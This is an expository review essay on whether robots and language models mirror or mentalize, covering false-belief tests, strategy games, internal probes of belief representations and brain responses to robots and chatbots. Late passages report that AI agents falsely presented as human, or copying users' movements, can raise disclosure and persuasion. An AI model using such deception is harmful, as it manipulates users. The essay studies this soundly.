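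A partner may also use gestures the agent hasn't learned. Kahl and Kopp left the digit 4 out of their model's training and then showed the model a 4. None of its stored stroke sequences fitted, and its prediction errors stayed high. These errors could mark the digit as new, much as a poor fit did for Vince. Even so, the model's top level seemed to settle on one of the digits it had been trained on.

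The 2015 agents can also misinterpret familiar gestures, because they treat a gesture's shape as its meaning. Ben might trace a circle to order another round of drinks. The robot could recognise the circle, trace one back and get a nod, but still fail to identify his request for drinks.

Differences in body would also interfere with repair. The 2015 agents accept that they agree only after the receiver has correctly repeated the gesture, so a robot with one arm could never confirm a gesture that takes two. The 2018 model avoids the correspondence problem by assuming that the partner's movements have already been converted into the model's own frame of reference.

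No people took part in any of these simulations, but *Shall We Dance?* (Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara, 2026) paired a robot with a person to dance hand in hand. The robot predicts how the dance will continue. When the person moves differently, the robot uses the prediction error to revise its belief about what the person intends, until the two are in step again. Both partners move at once, and their bodies differ. But the intention concerns only how to move, and the robot can sense the person's movements through their joined hands, so it doesn't need to represent anyone's beliefs about the world.

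*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) studied people working with an agent driven by a language model in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The layout forced the person and the agent to coordinate their movements to avoid collisions, and they could communicate as they worked. This setting can test mentalizing and communication with real people, but it doesn't test how mentalizing combines with mirroring, because the agent doesn't use a motor system of its own to recognise what people do. A test of the combination would compare agents that have both systems with agents that have only mirroring and agents that have only mentalizing, and give them all the same chances to ask questions and correct mistakes.

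## Do language models mentalize without a built-in mechanism?

Engineers built the ability to represent a partner into the agents that gestured and cooked together, but nobody built it into language models. These models learn mainly by predicting text, and companies then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. But much of what people write is about what someone wants, suspects or has misunderstood. A model continuing the story of Ben and his empty cup will do better if it keeps track of what he missed while he was at the door.

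### Stories about mistaken people

Language models' early scores on mentalizing tests were high. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them (described in Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a wider set of published tests, and it matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. However, those tests may have been in GPT-4's training data. When another group wrote new tests, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

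Tomer Ullman raised a more basic objection in 2023. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, passed the original task but failed this version and many similar ones, attributing a false belief to someone who could see the truth. It seemed to match the story to a familiar type and give the usual answer.

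In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tried the same kinds of changes on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. They wrote new stories because Ullman's had been online for years. The newer models handled most of the changes. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also helped. In one story, Jake packs toys into a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why.

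The models still did poorly on two of Ullman's changes. GPT-5 got half marks and the others none when the container was transparent, and every model scored zero when an object was put on something instead of in it. In one such story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is lying in the open, so Adu should see it on coming home. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task", and it answered that Adu would look on the chest.

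This looks like the habit that Ullman suspected. De Haan and colleagues think instead that the models fail because these changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Keller and Eisenmann report a result from Pi and colleagues that supports this explanation. Many of the errors on Ullman's tasks disappeared when the text spelled out what the change implied, for example that the person could see into the bag. The models could then often work out the belief, so they had failed at least partly because they hadn't worked out what the person could see. The new test was also small, and de Haan and colleagues give no human scores for it, so some people might send Adu to the chest first too.

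Models also often misjudge whether an observation is a good enough reason to change one's mind. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Noor, who believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if the foam tastes of almond, but not if she merely notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because it might be for another drink. Across 2,415 such clues, the best of 18 models correctly judged whether the character's belief should change 86% of the time. The best model scored 75% on choosing what the character would then believe. Three graduate students scored about 94% on both tasks.

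Models often treated a striking but weak clue as decisive. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgement, since the carton should make almond milk at least a little more likely. The test also did not include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Games against opponents of known depth

Someone reading a story gets all the evidence at once and usually answers questions about a person who will never react to the answer. In a repeated game, a player has to infer an opponent's thinking from their moves, while the opponent responds to the player's. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 2,099 model agents with 251 people in two such games. Each agent was a separate run of GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers collected the models' choices between August and October 2025,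 and companies have since replaced those models with stronger ones.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer simultaneously decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer does not. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and took into account what the employee would expect it to do. The human players thought they were playing against a person.

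Suppose an employee has shirked for five rounds without an inspection. Sohail and colleagues used three main accounts of what might happen next:

- **Learning from reward.** The employee keeps a running value for each action and moves it towards the latest payoff. Shirking has paid well, so the employee shirks again. This requires no idea of the employer's mind.
- **First-order mentalizing.** The employee estimates how likely the employer is to inspect, and updates the estimate after each round: new estimate = old estimate + η × (what the employer did − old estimate). An inspection counts as 1 and no inspection as 0, and η sets the speed of learning. With η at 0.3, an inspection would raise an estimate of 0.20 to 0.44. After five rounds without one, the estimate is low, so the employee shirks.
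- **Second-order mentalizing.** The employee also considers how their own choices change what the employer expects. The employer has seen five rounds of shirking and probably expects a sixth, so an inspection is likely and the employee works. Another number, κ, sets how much weight this consideration gets.

Sohail and colleagues fitted each account to the players' choices and estimated how well it would predict choices not used in the fitting. They also compared these accounts with one in which the player chooses randomly between working and shirking and learns nothing. Some models played a second version of the game, in which they were instructed to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

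| Player | Average points per round | Account that fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | Second-order |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Second-order |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Learning from reward |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict | 27.8 | Second-order |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Learning from reward |
| DeepSeek, told to predict | 25.1 | First-order |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | No learning account beat random mixing |
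| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to predict | 22.4 | Second-order |

Without any hint, GPT-5 did about as well as people, but GPT-4.1 did so only when told to predict. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 chose to work in 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1%, so the employer could repeatedly catch them shirking.

The instruction to predict raised every model's earnings, but better mentalizing can't be the whole reason, because only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, while DeepSeek was at chance and Gemini was below it. The instruction may have helped partly by stopping the models from shirking every time, since groups that switched more often between working and shirking generally earned more.

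The second-order account described Gemini's choices best, even though Gemini was bad at predicting the employer, so the fitted accounts should be interpreted with caution. A close fit means that the choices follow a certain pattern, which a model might produce by some other method. The fit was imperfect even for GPT-5, which switched in 53% of rounds, while simulated players using its fitted account switched in only 43%.

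Rock-paper-scissors tested whether players adjust the depth of their reasoning to the opponent. The opponents were programs with three depths of reasoning, and each played blocks of 40 rounds. The depth-0 program did not reason about the player's thinking, and depths 1 and 2 each added one step of reasoning. The best reply is to reason one step deeper than the program. For the models, Sohail and colleagues replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models tend to favour some of the usual words over others.

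GPT-5 outscored people at every depth of opponent reasoning, by about 1.6 standard deviations overall. Against deeper opponents, people scored slightly worse, DeepSeek scored much worse, and GPT-5 scored better. Sohail and colleagues also fitted a model that estimates, round by round, how deeply the player thinks the opponent reasons. By its estimates, GPT-5 usually reasoned one step deeper than its opponent, while people clearly did so only against the simplest one.

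The scores are better established than this explanation of them. Agents that seemed to choose the right depth more often did not reliably earn more. Each GPT-5 agent met only one opponent, and the researchers combined three runs into one "player" for the analysis, whereas people had to adjust to three opponents in a row. The models had unlimited time and received a list of the last ten rounds before every choice, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. GPT-5 might also have found the patterns that a program with fixed rules leaves in its moves, without representing what the program expected.

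### Answering a question about a mind and acting on the answer

A robot waiter might correctly answer that Ben mistakenly thinks his cup is full, yet do nothing as he lifts it to his mouth. Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to track or predict mental states, from functional theory of mind, the ability to use this to act sensibly. False-belief stories mainly test the literal kind. A model needs both to be useful to people who never ask it what they believe.

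In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested the functional kind with Schelling points, choices that stand out enough for people to settle on them without communicating. Two copies of a model each get a job, such as tailor or surgeon, and the same four words in random order: bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches. They win if they choose the same word. The sensible choice depends on what each player knows, and the instructions state this to both of them.

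| What the players know | Expected word | How often the models both chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches, which suits both | Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always, most others less than half the time |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | Scalpel, because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring | Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always, most others 20–30% |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle, which favours neither | Most models 10–30% if told to consider what the other knows, and hardly ever otherwise |

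Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. When only the tailor knew both jobs, pairs usually failed because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew about the tailor. When neither knew, players tended to choose the word that suited their own job. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in that condition unless the instructions told it to consider the other player's knowledge. These errors resemble human egocentric bias. In many other games, the players correctly tracked who knew what in their written reasoning but still chose different words.

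Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be somewhat inflated because the same model invented the jobs and words, which may have made the intended associations easier for it to identify. Rocca and colleagues also have no human scores yet, and people might not choose "bicycle" either. A tailor who saw "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player was a surgeon and reasonably choose "stitches". The condition in which only one player knows both jobs is better evidence, because the instructions give that player a clear reason to prefer the other's word.

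Some models do act well on beliefs in other settings. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether players could bring about beliefs by planning and acting. GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people on the false-belief tasks.

A model may fail to act well because it doesn't work out another agent's belief or because it doesn't use that belief. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated these two failures with a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins if the actions match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly how strongly each one expected the player to choose either action. They could compare a model's estimate of that expectation with the true value, or give the model the true value.

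Their main subject was GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5. It chose the best action in 67% of 54 decisions when it had to estimate the opponent's expectation from earlier rounds, and in 96% when the researchers supplied the true expectation. In a separate test with 216 decisions, GPT-5.4's own estimates had an average squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 for always answering 50%. Difficulty with arithmetic cannot explain this, because when GPT-5.4 received the program's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the program's next move to within a thousandth of the correct value in 96% of cases.

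In this game, GPT-5.4 was much better at using a belief than at inferring one from behaviour. Systems that leave the inference to a separate Bayesian step avoid some of this weakness. But supplying the belief made the task much easier. A seeker that expects Ben to choose the left-hand place will probably look there, so a player who knows this needs only a simple rule to choose well. The result is also based on just 54 decisions from six matches.

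Xie and colleagues also found that a model can play better without getting better at tracking beliefs. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on good moves from recorded games. Against an opponent that modelled how others learn, it went from losing 13.5 points per match as seeker to gaining 2.3. A version trained to write out a prediction before each move also played better, but its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than a constant guess. This makes it harder to treat GPT-5's wins at rock-paper-scissors as proof of mentalizing, because in a game with two or three possible moves, a player often needs only a rough idea of what the opponent will do.

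### Where a model keeps a character's belief

Researchers can also look inside a model while it reads a story. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from these numbers, much as neuroscientists train a classifier to identify a grip from the activity of a monkey's cells.

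By 2024, researchers had used probes to find traces of characters' beliefs inside language models. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes two of these studies. Zhu and colleagues could read what a character believed from a model's internal numbers, and could change the belief by altering those numbers. Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes could read the true state of the story from the earliest layers, but a character's beliefs only from the middle ones.

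Steele and colleagues asked how a model distinguishes a person's belief from the facts. Their texts say, for instance, that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it is. The model might store the belief and the fact in separate places, or store both colours in the same way and pick one when the question comes.

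To find out, Steele and colleagues ran a model on two texts with different colours and copied a small part of the numbers from one run into the other. They searched for the part that changed the model's answer to the other text's colour. The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief worked about 90% as well on questions about the real cup. This part, which they call a value slot, therefore holds a colour whether it is real or only what someone believes.

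The choice between the two colours happens later, at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took a small part of the numbers from that point in another text, which described someone's belief about a different object in a third colour. They inserted it when the model was about to give the cup's real colour. The model then answered with Anna's colour every time. It would have answered with the third colour if the inserted part had carried a colour. A similar part taken from a text about a fact switched the answer from Anna's colour to the real one.

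Steele and colleagues call these parts routers because they direct the question to the belief or the fact. The two routers are largely separate, and a model depends on them in normal use. Removing the belief router from the model OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

The slot also holds beliefs that the text doesn't state. In another set of texts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint, so the model has to infer Carol's belief from what she saw. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief, adding a line about what the person saw hardly ever changed the answer. The part of the numbers that controlled answers about inferred beliefs overlapped with the part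 that controlled answers about stated beliefs, so each part could also control most answers of the other kind.

Steele and colleagues did these experiments on small models, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and on short, formulaic texts. The models didn't have to predict what Anna would do. Steele and colleagues also report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fiction, the past and hypothetical situations. The routers may therefore be part of a general system for keeping track of what is true according to someone or something. Such a system would be useful for mentalizing but not specific to minds.

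### How this compares with the brain

Jamali and colleagues read characters' beliefs from single cells in patients, much as a probe reads them from a model, but they did not alter the cells to see what changed. Steele and colleagues could remove part of their model and watch the model fail, so they have better evidence about cause, though for a much simpler task.

Arioli and colleagues argued that the brain partly separates representing a belief from handling its conflict with one's own. The language models show a loose parallel, in that the content of a belief is separate from the choice of whose view to report. But Arioli and colleagues were describing brain regions, whereas a router is a pattern in lists of numbers that the researchers found by searching for whatever changed an answer. The similarity in function gives no reason to think that the brain and the models work alike.

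Some of the models' errors also resemble human errors. A smaller model, with 3 billion connections, was right on only 28% of questions about what one character thought another believed, whereas guessing between the two colours would have given 50%. It tended to answer with the real colour, much as young children name the place where the object really is. Larger models also gave the real colour when the question did not specify whose view to give.

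The shared slot is compatible with both simulation and theory, since a system that applied explicit rules about minds could also store Anna's colour in the same format as the real one. Hurley required a simulator to reuse the mechanism that produces its own states, but the "reality" in these experiments is only what the text presents as true. Sharing a format is also much less than running Anna's beliefs through one's own decision-making.

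### Learned mentalizing or regularities of text

Language models may have learned to mentalize because it helps them predict text, or they may have learned only which words tend to follow which kinds of story. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested how far the regularities of text can explain people's answers. They compared 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 613 people.

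Each passage was a false-belief story, or a version in which the character saw the object move. It ended just before naming the place where the character thought the object was or would look for it. For each model, the researchers compared the probabilities of the old and new places as the next word. Only 14 of the 41 models distinguished reliably between characters who had and hadn't seen the move. The best models chose the right place in 74.5% of passages and the average model in 56%, compared with about 83% for people and 50% for guessing.

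A change in wording, by contrast, affected people and models similarly. Both were more likely to choose the old place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when the thought may be wrong, and that a reader can learn this from text alone. The models' probabilities could not fully explain the larger effect of what John had seen. This suggests that people draw on something beyond the regularities these models had learned, even though the models were trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

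The result does not establish a limit on what models can learn from text. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's size, and Trott and colleagues left out the best commercial models. Their method also gave the models no chance to reason before answering. But GPT-5's success does not show that text alone is enough, because OpenAI also trained it to reason through problems and has not disclosed its training data.

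Keller and Eisenmann reject the argument that, because their training goal is so simple, language models can only be repeating memorised patterns. They think this argument confuses the goal of training with the abilities that training can produce. They are right, since the goal of predicting the next word does not specify a method, and one good method for stories about mistaken people is to track what each of them has seen. But this shows only that learned mentalizing is possible, and we still need evidence of where it happens.

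The two readings also overlap. A model could learn from text that people who did not see an object move expect it to be where they left it, and theory-theorists attribute the same kind of principle to people. The important question is how widely a model can apply it. The experiments on routers are good evidence that some models do more than recognise familiar stories, because the answers followed what Carol saw, and a router trained on the word "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced". The flower on the suitcase is evidence of a limit, since a model that fully understood the principle would apply it only to people who could not see the flower.

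The evidence for mentalizing is strongest when a model is told who saw what, and weaker when it has to infer a belief from a series of actions. GPT-5 did well in the games, but Xie and colleagues' results show why winning does not prove that a model mentalizes. They propose games in which a player who tracks the opponent's beliefs would make different moves from one who only follows patterns. Researchers could combine these games with experiments that remove the model's internal record of the opponent's beliefs, to see whether its play changes.

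## Do people respond to artificial agents as they respond to people?

Designers can also use mirroring and mentalizing without building either into a machine, because users already have both abilities. If a robot waiter looks and moves enough like a person, Ben may respond to it as he would to a human waiter. He may follow its gaze to the table it is about to serve, or guess from its reach which cup it will take.

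In *Robots As Intentional Agents*, Wiese, Metta and Wykowska (2017) argue that robots should activate the social areas of the user's brain much as human partners do. They expect people who see such a robot as an agent with intentions to feel more connected to it and work with it more easily. There is plenty of evidence about which brain areas robots activate, but much less about whether robots that activate the social areas more are better partners.

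### Robots and the mirror system

Researchers have used automatic imitation to test whether robots set off mirroring. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, review experiments in which participants moved an arm back and forth while watching a person or robot move in the same direction or at right angles. Participants' movements became less steady when they watched a person move at right angles, but not when they watched an industrial robot arm do so. A humanoid robot had a weaker effect than a person, and this effect disappeared when researchers hid the robot's body under a cloth.

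Brain scans have also produced mixed results. An early experiment found a stronger premotor response to human actions than to robotic ones, and the researchers concluded that this area mirrors only living things. Later scans found premotor and parietal responses to both human and robotic hands. The viewer's task may also affect the response. People in the later scans had to attend to the action, whereas those in an experiment that found weaker mu suppression for a robot only had to count the pauses in a film.

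Mirror areas seem mainly to help people identify movements, so these results suggest that people recognize a robot's grasp as a grasp. They don't show that people think the robot has a reason for it. Wykowska and colleagues conclude that responses depend more on beliefs about the agent when the mental process is more complex. For example, in some experiments people followed a robot's gaze less than a person's, apparently because they doubted there was a mind behind it.

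### Robots and the mentalizing network

In *Distinct Neural Systems Involved in Agency and Animacy Detection*, Gobbini, Gentili and colleagues (2011) scanned 12 people while they watched short videos of facial expressions. An actor, an actress and a robot with movable eyebrows, eyelids and lips each expressed six emotions, such as fear and happiness. Human and robot faces both activated mirror areas, but human faces produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the left anterior temporal cortex, which Gobbini and colleagues associate with mentalizing.

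But the robot's expressions were also harder to read. Viewers correctly named 84% of the human expressions and 51% of the robot's (guessing would have given 17%), and they rated the robot's as less intense. The medial prefrontal cortex may therefore have responded less because the robot conveyed less emotion, rather than because viewers knew it was a machine.

Wang and Quadflieg (2015), in *In our own image?*, studied people who viewed robots interacting with humans. They took 40 photographs of two people interacting, in scenes ranging from giving directions to proposing marriage, and made a second version of each in which a humanoid robot called Nao replaced one of the people. In a brain scanner, 26 volunteers judged whether one figure was helping the other. Afterwards they rated the scenes, the robot and the person it had replaced on scales from 1 to 7.

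| Average rating | Two people | Person and robot |
|---|---|---|
| How eerie the scene seemed | 1.40 | 3.16 |
| How believable the scene seemed | 5.89 | 3.75 |
| How capable of emotion the replaced person or robot looked | 6.20 | 3.68 |
| How intelligent the replaced person or robot looked | 5.45 | 4.29 |

Within the mentalizing network, the left temporoparietal junction was more active for scenes with two people, while the precuneus and the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex were more active for scenes with a robot. Wang and Quadflieg suggest that viewers worked out what the people were thinking in each situation but relied on familiar social scripts to interpret the robot. This is plausible, but they infer how viewers were thinking from where their brains were active. The edited photographs may also have looked odd, since viewers found the robot scenes eerier when they found them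 less believable.

Wang and Quadflieg found no reliable link between people's ratings of how eerie a robot looked and how emotional or intelligent it looked. This did not support their suspicion that robots become eerie when people see a mind in them. Eeriness is still a problem for designers who try to make robots more human. Researchers call the dip in people's liking for almost-human agents the uncanny valley. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) includes an experiment in which trust also dipped, though less sharply.

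Looking human may also matter less than seeming sociable. In *Beyond human-likeness*, Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) had 42 people play rock-paper-scissors in a scanner against a person, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot with expressive eyes, and a computer. The screen looked the same during play for every opponent, so any difference in brain activity had to come from what players believed about their opponent.

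The researchers predicted that activity in mentalizing areas would rise in steps from the computer to the mechanical robot, the humanoid and the person. They found a linear trend in several areas, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides. However, a test can find such a trend even when only one opponent stands out from the rest. Here the person accounted for most of the difference, and neither robot differed reliably from the computer in these areas during play. Average activity was also no higher than baseline, which is surprising for a game that is supposed to require mentalizing.

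Players rated the mechanical robot as more fun and more competitive than the humanoid. When Jastrzab and colleagues swapped the two robots' positions in the predicted order, the trend became stronger, and they concluded that how social a partner seems may matter at least as much as how human it looks. But they call this analysis exploratory, and brain responses to the two robots mostly did not differ reliably in direct comparisons. The two robots also differ in many ways besides sociability, so the idea should be tested with more robots.

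### Agents that copy their users

Human-looking robots rely on the user to mirror them, but an agent can also mirror the user. *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether this makes the agent more persuasive. The Psychologist reports that 69 students wearing virtual-reality headsets listened to a virtual speaker argue about campus security for 195 seconds. For some students, the speaker repeated their own head movements four seconds later, while for others it repeated an earlier listener's movements. The speaker was more persuasive and received better ratings when it copied the student it was addressing. The researchers excluded the eight students who noticed the copying from the analysis.

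Later experiments found weaker effects. In a 2016 experiment, 50 people took turns describing photographs with two virtual characters, one of which copied their head and upper-body movements with a delay of one or three seconds. Participants felt slightly more rapport with the character that copied them, but did not trust it more or feel closer to it. The same researchers then published their analysis plan before testing 40 more people. Copying had no reliable effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often people followed a character's advice in a virtual maze. The second result deserves more weight because the researchers could not choose among analyses after seeing the data.

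People are also more likely to notice copying if it comes too quickly. In the first of these experiments, 11 of 36 people noticed it at a delay of one second, compared with 1 of 26 at three seconds.

Another experiment compared two kinds of copying with no copying, while 117 people talked to a virtual man about groceries. When a person tilted their head to the right, he copied it by tilting his either to his left, like a reflection, or to his own right, using the same muscles. People who saw same-muscle copying liked him less than people he did not copy. Reflected copying did better than same-muscle copying, but not reliably better than no copying. If copying worked by matching the two partners' motor systems, same-muscle copying should have done best. Any benefit of copying seems to depend on how the movement looks.

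The evidence for physical robots is somewhat more favourable. *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025) cites experiments in which people trusted a robot more when it moved in time with them, and felt more rapport with service robots that mirrored their head and face movements. But moving in time with someone is different from copying them after a delay, and people may like it for other reasons, such as the robot being easier to predict.

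Few of these characters could hold a conversation. Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, gave a virtual counsellor a language model and had 20 people talk to four versions of it. The versions differed in whether the counsellor copied people's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching, and in whether it spoke neutrally or acknowledged their feelings and referred to what they had said. The wording was the most reliable influence on how empathetic the counsellor seemed. Copying was only marginally linked to how human it seemed.

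People whom the counsellor copied more often tended to rate it better, particularly women. But the counsellor could copy a smile only if the person smiled, and people who enjoy a conversation probably smile more. Their enjoyment, rather than the copying, may therefore explain the higher ratings. With only 20 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

### Conversation without a body

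*From robots to chatbots* points out that methods that measure the mirror system do not apply to a text chatbot, because it has no hands or face. Researchers instead keep the words the same and vary whether participants think a person or an AI produced them.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, compared how people respond to irony when they think it comes from a person or from an AI. A listener has to distinguish irony from a mistake. Fifty-nine people read short exchanges while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In one exchange, someone says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Half the participants thought the replies came from another person, and half thought they came from an AI companion.

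People interpreted these replies as ironic less often when they thought an AI had written them. Two brain responses to irony were also weaker: an early one linked to noticing a mismatch, and a later one linked to working out what the speaker means. Rao and colleagues conclude that people attribute intentions to AI, but less fully than to humans.

The readers' choices support this better than the brain recordings do. A weaker late brain response might mean that people looked less hard for an intention, or that they found it more easily. Rao and colleagues report that people who thought AI sincere and trustworthy seemed to need less effort to understand its irony. Participants may also have expected an AI to misunderstand more often. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, *A funny companion* (2025) found a mixed pattern for jokes too, with those attributed to AI producing a weaker response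 at first but a stronger one later.

The brain may register a difference that people do not report. Rao and colleagues describe a scanning experiment in which people's ratings did not distinguish a chatbot from a human, but a classifier could distinguish them using activity in mentalizing areas. They take this to mean that people unconsciously register that the partner is artificial. The classifier might instead have picked up differences in what the chatbot and the human wrote.

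Metzgar avoided this problem in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* by using an AI for every conversation. Twenty-three people each had 40 spoken conversations in a scanner with partners labelled as human or AI. They said more to supposed humans and felt more connected to them. Yet they used slightly more phrases about mental states with supposed AIs, which does not fit the idea that people stop thinking about minds when they talk to a machine. These differences in language were small, and they were statistically reliable on only 3 of the 12 measures Metzgar lists.

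The label can also change which partner seems better. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports that AI replies created more closeness than human replies, but only when people thought a human had written them. The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections* reports 492 participants across two randomised trials. According to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, an AI label reduced closeness whether a human or an AI was replying. People also wrote less when they believed they were talking to a machine, so their lower effort may explain part of the reduction. They still felt closer to the supposed AI after the conversation than before it.

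These effects may change as people get used to AI. Metzgar cites a 2024 survey in which people who used ChatGPT more often were more willing to attribute consciousness to it. Regular use might cause this, or people who were already more willing to do so might use ChatGPT more.

### From brain activity to a good partner

A designer who simply tried to increase activity in the social brain could end up with a robot that is confusing or unsettling. In Gobbini and colleagues' experiment, robot faces activated some mirror areas more than human faces did, perhaps because the robots' expressions were harder to interpret. In Wang and Quadflieg's experiment, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with how eerie people found the robot scenes.

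Brain activity is also an uncertain guide to what people feel. In 2019, Birgit Rauchbauer and colleagues scanned people while they talked in real time with a person or a robot. Lab Manager's *Speaking with a Robot Is Not as Pleasant* highlights activity in the basal ganglia, amygdala and hypothalamus. Medical Xpress' *Speaking with a robot is not as pleasant* (2019) links these areas to reward and social bonding. But the areas have other functions, and asking people whether they enjoyed the conversation would be a more direct test.

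Even if Ben's brain responded to the robot waiter exactly as it does to a person, that would not show that the robot understood him. The virtual man who talked about groceries understood nothing and moved through his script only when an experimenter pressed a button. People still gave him an average of more than 6 out of 9 for qualities such as friendliness and intelligence. Bailenson and Yee's speaker copied the listener's every head movement automatically, and this was enough to make it more persuasive.

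Copying can even make a machine seem more human than a person. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) asked people to tell another human from a computer when they could see only one dimension of movement. When the computer copied their movements, they identified the human less often than they would have by guessing.

People can also treat a machine socially without believing it has a mind. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford Nass in which people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did. They were being polite, much as they would be to a person, but this does not show they thought the computer had feelings.

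The greater risk is that people rely on understanding the agent does not have. Wiese and colleagues warn that people who use their model of a human to predict a robot will make mistakes wherever the robot does not behave like a human. Suppose the robot waiter smiles back at Ben and nods as he mentions a nut allergy. He would reasonably assume that a human waiter who did this had understood, but the robot may only have copied his nod. A robot with no face might have been safer, because Ben would probably have checked that it had understood.

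In the survey that Metzgar cites, about two-thirds of American adults were willing to attribute some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. This is weaker than believing that ChatGPT is conscious, and it is little evidence that they would trust it with something like an allergy. Children may be more vulnerable. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) warns that they may trust an AI partner too much and rely on it even when it is wrong.

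People can also underestimate artificial agents. Rao and colleagues' participants were more likely to see irony in a reply when they thought a human had written it, but some current models can track what a person in a story knows. People may ignore good advice from an agent that seems less capable than it is.

Companies have a reason to encourage people to think an agent is more human than it is. People felt closest to Kleinert's AI when they mistook it for a human. In a small experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, and disclosed more to the one introduced as a person. Bailenson and Yee warned in 2005 that designers could manipulate people by having agents automatically copy them. The later experiments suggest that copying head movements is a weak way to do this,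 and that convincing words and falsely presenting the agent as human work better.

To show that a humanlike design makes a better partner, researchers would have to measure how well people and robots work together, and whether people can predict what the robot will do and when it will fail. Wiese and colleagues suggest designs that let people switch between treating a robot as a person and treating it as a machine. A robot waiter could nod only when it has recorded an order, and repeat Ben's allergy back to him so that he can correct any mistake.

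## Does representing others like oneself make an agent considerate?

A robot waiter that repeats Ben's nut allergy back to him has the right information, but that alone gives it no reason to keep nuts off his plate. Some researchers think empathy could supply the reason. When people see someone in pain, parts of their brains respond much as they do to their own pain, and people with a stronger shared response tend to treat others better. They argue that if a machine represented harm to other people as it represents harm to itself, it should be reluctant to harm them.

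*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) bases this argument on several findings about people. In people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy, responds in unusually similar ways to their own distress and to other people's. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap when they see someone in pain, and they are more likely to deceive and manipulate. Altruists lie less when a lie would hurt someone.

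These are correlations from separate studies. People who pay close attention to others might show more overlap and also treat others better, without the overlap causing the better treatment.

### Sharing a feeling, understanding it and caring about it

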